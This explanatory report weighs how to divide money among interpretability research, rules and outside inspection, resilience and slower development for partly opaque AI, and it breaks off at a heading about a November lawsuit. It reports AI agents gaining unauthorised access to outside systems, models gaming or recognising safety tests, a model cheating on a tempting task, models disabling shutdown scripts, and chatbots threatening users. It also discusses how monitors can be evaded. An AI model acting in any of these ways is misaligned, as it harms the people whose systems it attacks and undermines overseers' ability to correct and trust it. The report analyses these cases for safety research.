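# Investment priorities for managing risk from powerful AI systems that remain partly opaque

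## What is hidden inside AI systems, and the ways to manage the risk

The most capable AI systems are opaque in that even the people who make them cannot fully explain or predict how the systems behave. A company can put thousands of test questions to a model it trained, record every answer, and still only partly understand how the model reached any one of them. People who take the resulting risk seriously disagree about how to divide money and skilled staff among four options: research into the inner workings of models, rules and outside inspection, society's ability to withstand failures, and slower development.

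By late 2026, the capabilities of AI systems had made the question urgent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, speed up AI research itself, and work alongside other AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task on their own over many steps. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI judged that this progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe for the legal site Lawfare, lists accidents from that year in which agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted against outside computer systems. In one of them, OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,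 and at OpenAI itself.

### A complete record without an explanation

A language model is a file of numbers, billions of them in a modern system. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines these with the stored ones through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The result is a score for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The computer uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes during these steps are called the model's activations. The developer can print out every stored number and every activation.

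Engineers do not write down the methods an AI model uses to translate, add or program. The model acquires these abilities through training. Its stored numbers start out more or less random. A computer compares the model's guess at the next word in a text with the real one, then shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this many times. Later rounds reward good answers and completed tasks in much the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, in which a simple rule produces very intricate organisms.

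The method a model learns in training can be strange even when the task is easy. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was trained on such sums and learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, a tool from the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect, even though the network was small and they had access to every number in it.

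According to the same review, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. By that standard, opacity comes in degrees, and a partial explanation can be worth funding.

### One sum, from outside and from inside

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95.

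A black-box method uses only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Here, it shows that the answer is right, and testing a few thousand more sums would give an error rate. A tester can also ask the model how it got the answer. Claude described the method taught in school, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

A white-box method also uses the activations. When the researchers traced these, they found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit must be 5, the answer is 95. The researchers suspect that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without them. Claude's description of its method was wrong, but that doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

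A mismatch between how a model says it reached an answer and what it computed internally is harmless when the model is explaining a sum. It matters more in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, because overseers read it to learn what the model is doing. Anthropic got mixed results when it compared Claude's chain of thought with its internal computation. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote as though it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of one in its activations.

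Overseers still rely on the chain of thought because it is the best material they have. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, called it the most informative monitoring signal available. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading it did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only a model's actions. But its value is probably falling. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from many organisations, warned that it might prove fragile, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as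 they grow more intelligent. It bases this forecast on what a model can do without written reasoning and how much it can control the reasoning it writes, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies.

White-box methods could not simply replace other methods. In the 2025 tracing work, a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Taylor and colleagues report that by May 2026 builders had begun to use the simplest white-box tools in some products, while the more advanced ones remained experimental.

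### Three sources of opacity

"Opaque" can describe several different problems, and money that solves one can do nothing for another. *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell's article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and an opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. With today's most capable models, technical training is no longer enough, because specialists lack an explanation too, and the amount of activity has become a separate obstacle. The three problems are now that a developer may not understand its model, that it may keep secret what it does know, and that there is too much activity for anyone to read.

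If a company does not understand its own model, the remedy is research, because a law cannot force it to disclose an explanation it does not have. Amodei argued against mandating internal "brain scans" of models for a similar reason: the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require.

Secrecy differs from ignorance because the knowledge already exists. A builder may hold test results, incident logs and unreleased models that outsiders never see. To address secrecy, money should go to disclosure rules and to inspectors with real access. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose placing independent evaluators inside a builder to test its safety claims, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Outsiders also have trouble telling secrecy from ignorance, because until someone uncovers an incident, they see the same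 thing whether the builder missed it or kept it quiet. Winter notes that OpenAI agents attacked a software service in May, and that independent researchers discovered the attack months later.

Overseeing large volumes of AI work requires spending on computing power, monitoring software and staff to follow up alerts. Agents work for long stretches and in large numbers, so nobody can read everything they produce. Builders therefore use one AI system to review the actions and written reasoning of another, a practice that UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls typical. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that builders use internally, and builders often make the monitors from their own models. The monitor is also an opaque system, so somebody has to check it too.

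All three troubles turned up in the Hugging Face incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post, cites OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. That is a failure to read available information, and switching on an existing monitor costs little compared with a research programme. But the statement is OpenAI's own, and the incident did not test it because the monitor was not running. Investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers could not either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for mentions of activations or interpretability and found none. The post's title implies that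 the problem was a failure to read, but Henry concedes that the tools for reading so long an episode are still at an early stage, so some of what went unread may also have been unreadable.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Hidden mechanisms matter because tests can cover only a sample of the situations a system will meet. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model will score well on more photographs of anglers but go wrong on a fish in water, and testers will discover this only if they think to include such a picture. Someone who could read the model's mechanism would see immediately that it relied on fingers. A general-purpose agent can meet vastly more situations than a fish classifier, so any set of tests covers a much smaller share of them.

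The failure that worries people most is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives an example from one of the institute's own evaluations of hacking ability, in which agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this type while it tightened security.

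A harder problem arises when a system can tell that it is being tested. Amodei compares testing for deceit by watching behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but should not be relied on. Researchers call it evaluation gaming when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour to suit. The ability to detect tests is spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do.

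It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results. The best comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what would be expected if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true.

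A small experiment on another model may well agree with this finding, though it seems at first to contradict it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, and in 7% when the prompt included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. The added line announces a test but also hints at what the test measures, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The experiment took a couple of days, and the chart covers a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the model cheats in general. Still, a test score that changes this much when one sentence is added is a poor guide to behaviour without that sentence. Errors in either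 direction are harmful, because a developer that cannot apply test results to real use does not know which of its safeguards are needed.

Testing and monitoring have some value. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that existing techniques largely worked for the systems of the time. By December 2026 the institute was more concerned. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

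### Four options, and who can pay

- Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. If it works well enough, builders could look for dangerous tendencies directly instead of hoping that a test brings them out.
- Rules and inspection oblige builders to disclose how they assess danger and let outside evaluators check the answer. They work mainly against secrecy, though a company that has to show evidence also has a reason to go and gather some.
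- Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever a particular model does. Well-maintained software and working backups are useful even if nobody ever explains how the models work.
- Slowing down means delaying the training or release of more capable models, whether a builder chooses to or a government requires it. It postpones the danger and gives the other three kinds of work time to catch up.

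Builders can fund all four, and much work on the newest models needs their cooperation. Interpretability has the widest range of possible funders. Amodei urges rival companies to spend more on it and notes that universities and independent researchers can study many parts of it without huge computing resources. Philanthropies fund it too. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

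Governments and charities can both fund inspection, but only governments can make it compulsory. UK AISI, a government body, describes its role as helping industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to mandate requirements. Resilience is mostly the responsibility of governments and of whoever runs the hospitals, power grids, banks and software that an AI failure could damage.

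A builder that slows down loses revenue and its position against rivals, and a grant can't easily make up for those losses. Amodei suggested that governments could partly offset them by giving builders more time. He argued that export controls on advanced chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use some of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. Without such a lead, he expected competition with China to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

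## Interpretability first, or one safeguard among several

The best-known case for putting interpretability first is Amodei's April 2025 essay. It starts from the premise that behavioural tests are weak evidence about deceit. At the time, researchers had got models to lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody had caught a model in ordinary use deceiving people to gain power. The debate rested on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both reactions. He thought looking inside models was the most likely way to find conclusive evidence, and doubted that companies would slow down for anything less.

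The incidents of 2026 have since revealed harmful conduct in real systems without anyone examining the systems' internals. They don't settle Amodei's main question, which is whether such a system has a general tendency to deceive people and seek power or only went wrong on a particular task.

Amodei also traces several other risks to opacity. A builder can put filters on a model to stop it from helping someone make a weapon, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the model into answering anyway. The builder learns of each one only when somebody tries it. Amodei suggests that a builder who could see inside the model might block jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge it contains. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work. For example, a lender that is legally required to explain its mortgage decisions can't leave them to a model that nobody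 can explain. If these problems have one cause, a single research programme could reduce all of them, which is a good reason to fund it ahead of narrower fixes. But most of these benefits were hopes in 2025, and they depend on how completely researchers can see inside models.

### A race on its own timetable

In the essay, Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because powerful AI may arrive before the tools to inspect it are ready. He expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He wanted interpretability to become something like a medical scan for models, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, openings for jailbreaks, and other faults. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably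 detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly that the full scan, sophisticated and reliable even on very advanced AI, would be achieved within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's forecast of five to ten years from April 2025 puts the scan between 2030 and 2035. If powerful systems arrive in 2027, it will be at least three years late. The lead of one or two years that he hoped to gain from export controls would move the deadline to 2029 at best. On these figures, interpretability will come too late unless the research beats his forecast or powerful AI arrives later than he feared. Amodei replies that success is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes some faults easier to find. That is reasonable, but it weakens the argument for giving interpretability priority, because a funder then has to compare the partial benefit of incomplete interpretability with the partial benefits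 of better tests, monitors and inspections.

Amodei wanted companies, universities and charities to put more people and money into interpretability research. He also wanted the export controls, and he wanted governments to require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. A disclosure rule avoids the difficulty that made him oppose mandatory scans, because a company can report whatever method it currently uses, while a mandate would have to specify one.

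Anthropic had a commercial stake in this programme. Amodei said the company would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that pay extra for explanations, and he invited competitors to prevent this by investing too. He also said interpretability was not the only tool for reducing risk, so he and his critics disagree about how much weight to give it.

### Why a look inside may not settle the matter

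Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. In May 2025 Nanda argued that no current method, white-box or black-box, was likely to be highly reliable against systems far more capable than people. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive system can produce whatever answers its overseers want, but it would be much harder for it to fake its internal computation. Nanda accepts that outward behaviour can mislead, but thinks it is a mistake to hold black-box methods to a strict standard without holding interpretability to the same one.

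Interpretability tools describe a model only approximately, and the part they leave out could contain what matters, so it is especially hard to prove that something is absent. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deceit has learned something definite, but one who searches most of a model and finds none can't tell whether the search missed it. Nanda still wanted interpretability funded, because it provides evidence that may fail in different cases from other methods. He also considered the forecast tentative, because large numbers of AI researchers might one day make progress that people could not.

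In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the branch of the field that tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons (its small computing units) and circuits (groups of neurons that work together on a task). They compare large models to the weather, which forecasters predict from pressure and temperature without following every molecule. They argue that systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts have properties that are easier to see at a higher level, and that describing such systems part by part may never explain them.

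Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument from size. An advanced model's stored numbers fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. They reason that if so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary leaves out the unusual cases, which are often where the danger is.

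The argument is less convincing when the question is narrow. The image model that identified fish by the anglers' fingers was also a large file of numbers, yet one sentence is enough to describe its fault. But a sceptical reader replying to a later essay by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that a researcher can't be sure of even a narrow answer without showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. A short explanation can therefore expose a fault, but it can't establish that a model has none. Builders could rely on Amodei's scan alone only if it came close to establishing that.

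Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on a decade of this work "roughly nonexistent" and recommended cutting its resources and planning on the assumption that it will fail, though they did not ask researchers to stop. They would rather fund representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity spread across many neurons. The AI Frontiers article describes this as their own line of work, so they have a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering is also a white-box method, so a funder who took their advice would move some money from one way of studying models' internals to another, and could still think such study worthwhile.

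### What Google DeepMind gave up

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind, where an interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of thought and agents working in complicated settings. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly. Finally, the team thought very powerful AI within two to five years was likely enough to favour work that would be useful by then.

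The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows what it thought had gone wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of recognisable concepts. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured success largely by how closely the rewritten version matched the original. The match improved, but nobody could say how close it had to be to help with safety. The team learned more by trying the tools on practical tasks. They were good at finding unexpected things, but often lost to simpler methods when researchers already knew what to look for. The team now starts with a task on which success would count as progress in safety, and tries the simplest method first.

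Sometimes the simplest method, reading a model's chain of thought, is enough to explain its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought showed that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't satisfy together, although the behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. Another research group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

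Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants the next researcher who joins the field to choose practical work. It does not ask anyone to spend less on studying the inside of models, which puts it closer to Amodei than to Hendrycks and Hiscott. One objection is that great discoveries rarely come from people who demand to know in advance how their work will be useful. A reader argued, for example, that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. The team says this might be right and that its members disagree about it, but it suspects that curiosity already draws more researchers to basic science than its value warrants. It also finds it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded, so it is advising the next researcher without knowing how many people already work on it.

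### The case for still trying to understand everything

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao defended the larger ambition in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to fixing software by adding lines that print out a few values at a time. A programmer who works this way runs many experiments and pieces together a confusing picture, but often finds several wrong assumptions at once after switching to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step. Gao adds that future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, so a safeguard that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If people understand why it works, they have some chance of foreseeing the failure.

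Gao can point to progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team used small models built from scratch to be easy to read, so the gain does not transfer directly to the models that developers sell. On the strictest measures Gao can think of, every existing technique scores exactly zero. The next target is a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. This is a respectable reason to keep some funding for research that is unlikely to succeed, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide next year whether a model is safe to release.

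Another defence disputes the pessimists' starting point. Researchers had largely stopped trying to read individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by mixing unrelated ones together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October 2026, argues that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata helped to find some of that evidence and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

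Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the change. He thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from a neuron's job spreading to neighbouring jobs. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly, without training a second network to untangle it.

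Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a lot to gain from the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support from outside the company. It examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the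 cases they sampled.

A model may remain hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to predict a single word, or piece of a word, almost as well as it does with all of them. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron a second, a person would take more than three days without a break to read the labels of the neurons behind one word. The study doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, and AI agents could do much of the reading. But it suggests that Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection holds even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because so many of them act together.

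### What changed at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026 the interpretability team at Amodei's own company announced new priorities. The team had worked mainly on a long-term plan to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies that describe a model's processing at a higher level than individual components.

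This is partly because complete explanations have proved difficult and partly because there is demand for practical tools. Models increasingly reason without writing it down, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly. People also needed to find out why AI systems had attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up doing things they had been told not to do. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a log of its actions may not show. Tools that translate activations into text are practical enough for monitors that Anthropic now runs in its products, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

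The change supports the portfolio side's view of what interpretability can offer for now. Anthropic, the developer that invested most publicly in full understanding, has moved its main effort to partial tools, as DeepMind did a year earlier, and treats them as a supplement to other safeguards. About a year remains to meet the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. But the change also supports Amodei's argument that interpretability is needed because people would not be able to rely on behaviour alone. Anthropic's team now cites the weakening of black-box methods as a reason for urgency, and neither team has concluded that developers can do without looking inside their models. The announcements are better read as evidence for funding monitors and investigations first, with a smaller sum for full explanation, than as a reason to stop funding interpretability.

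### How much a second safeguard adds

The portfolio argument depends on safeguards failing in different cases. Suppose that AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful acts and that a monitor reading their chains of thought misses 10% of them, or 100 acts. A white-box monitor, which also misses 10%, is then added. If the two are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the white-box monitor stops 90 of those 100 acts and the combined miss rate falls to 1%. But if both monitors miss the same 100 acts, the white-box monitor stops none of them and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

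The combined miss rate of two safeguards is the first safeguard's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the added safeguard also misses. The added safeguard's overall miss rate can be a poor guide to that share.

| Safeguard added to one that misses 10% | Acts it misses among the 100 that got past | Combined miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses 10% overall, independently | 10 | 1% |
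| Misses 10% overall, including half of those 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Misses 10% overall, all of them among those 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Misses 50% overall, independently | 50 | 5% |

Suppose a developer already uses one black-box monitor. Adding a white-box monitor that misses half of all problems, but whose errors are independent of the first monitor's, helps as much as adding a second black-box monitor that is right 90% of the time but shares half of the first one's blind spots. Either addition would catch half of what the first monitor misses. This is the best argument for spending on interpretability while it is still unreliable. Two monitors that both read what a model writes will tend to fail together when the model leaves something out, while one that reads its activations has a chance of catching what was left out.

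Mediocre safeguards can work well together if their failures are independent enough. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful acts would together miss 0.1%, which is about the level Nanda tentatively suggested as a meaning for "highly reliable". The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, false alarms also add up. If two independent monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, together they flag almost 2%, and someone has to investigate all of them. Second, the calculation assumes that harmful acts occur at random. A capable system trying to avoid detection would look for cases that every monitor misses, which would raise the combined miss rate towards that of a single safeguard.

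Builders can also destroy the independence of a white-box monitor by training against it. Amodei compares interpretability to the questions that a teacher keeps back for the final exam. If a builder trains a model until the monitor stops flagging problems, a clean result no longer shows whether the model has lost the bad tendency or learned to compute in a way the monitor doesn't detect. Even a builder that doesn't train on the monitor directly will slowly leak information about it into the model by repeatedly checking the model and adjusting the training. Amodei therefore advises builders to be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results, and to limit how often they consult those results during a training run. The value of a white-box layer thus depends on builders' restraint as well as on research, and outsiders would need some way of knowing whether a builder had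 exercised that restraint.

### The comparison with medicines

Medicine gives a reason to doubt that builders need to look inside AI systems at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this kind of history to argue that, for medical AI, good evidence that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. On this view, money should go to better trials.

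A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a drug or a dummy pill and compares what happens to them. Researchers don't need to know how the drug works, because it does the same thing whether or not anyone is studying it. But patients may report feeling better just because they know the pill is real, so researchers hide who got which. Doctors accept drugs they can't explain partly because this concealment, called blinding, works well enough.

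An advanced AI system can notice that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team then suppressed the part of the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. DeepMind notes that the suppression itself could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but thinks this unlikely. The 8% was also measured in contrived situations, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

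A system that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. This makes trials even harder to rely on, because the tester may not know whether a test makes the system look better or worse. Running the test ten times as often reduces random error, but not error caused by the test itself. Trials also have to start again every few months, when builders replace their models, whereas a drug trial stays useful for decades because the tablet doesn't change.

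London's argument still works for a narrow system such as one that reads X-rays, provided that the trial resembles the clinic. It fails for a general-purpose agent because the agent can recognise that it is being tested, so the trial is no longer blind. The Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that blinding can be partly restored without a complete explanation of the model. The researchers used a single adjustment to the model's activations, which they derived from one pair of contrasting prompts. A model can also recognise a test without giving any outward sign. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases in which the model took itself to be under evaluation without saying so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Tools like these let a builder check whether a trial was blind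 and partly repair it when it wasn't, and they require much less investment than a full account of how the model works.

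## The case for putting rules and outside inspection first

People who would put rules first say that better science only lets a company discover that its product is dangerous. A company with a tool for checking whether a model recognised its safety test doesn't have to use the tool, publish the results, or hold the model back if the results are bad. The company still earns its money by releasing the product, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

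The head of at least one AI company accepts much of this argument. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

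The case for rules also rests on the fact that developers know things about their systems that the public doesn't. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, complaining that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and that lawmakers could not tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an older example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, which other researchers could have learned from. Microsoft could have written that report without a breakthrough in interpretability, and a law could have required it.

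The case for rules holds even if builders act in good faith. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to put business first, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei called some of these ordinary business, conceded that the company could have handled others better, and listed costly safety measures it had taken, such as delaying a model and supporting state laws. Both lists can be accurate, and a rule would be useful either way because it also binds competitors who care less about safety.

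### What each version demands

The demands range from publishing a document to stopping work altogether. They differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Demand | What the builder must do | What follows a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety tests, procedures and serious incidents | Outsiders find out, but the builder may go ahead |
| Inspection | Let an outside evaluator do the checking | The builder can't soften the finding, but may go ahead |
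| Permission before release | Pass an assessment first | The government can block the model |
| Liability | Pay for the harm its models cause | The builder decides, knowing it may have to pay later |
| Halt | Stop developing the most advanced models | The question doesn't arise, because there is no new model |

Casper and colleagues argue in detail for disclosure, though they would add independent risk assessments. Until recently, Anthropic also favored disclosure over stricter laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. It therefore supported laws that required developers to report their tests and incidents, hoping the reports would show what stricter laws should target.

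The organisations behind the September letter, among them Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, also asked for compulsory, independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and enforces. How well audits work depends largely on who is allowed to do them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares two proposals that would both require outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes standards or licensing for evaluators. A draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that leaked in October, let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. If they did, the incentive problem would move from the builder to its inspector.

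Amodei's mid-2026 essay then proposed requiring permission before release, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Senators were discussing something similar in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined the power to block models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Under the plan in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking such steps.

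A law can give the government power to block a model but make that power hard to use. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, Hashim reports, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of releasing the model. Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft, and Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security. Still, the draft was much weaker than the scheme the essay had led readers to expect, which is a good reason for someone other than an AI developer to write the law.

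People at the far end of this debate want the most advanced work to stop. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a government department to police the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are behind the bill, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Companies would need a permit for "advanced" AI, a term the department could redefine as technology changed, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause on advanced development to be the party's top priority when it takes control of Congress in January 2027.

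### The November lawsuit

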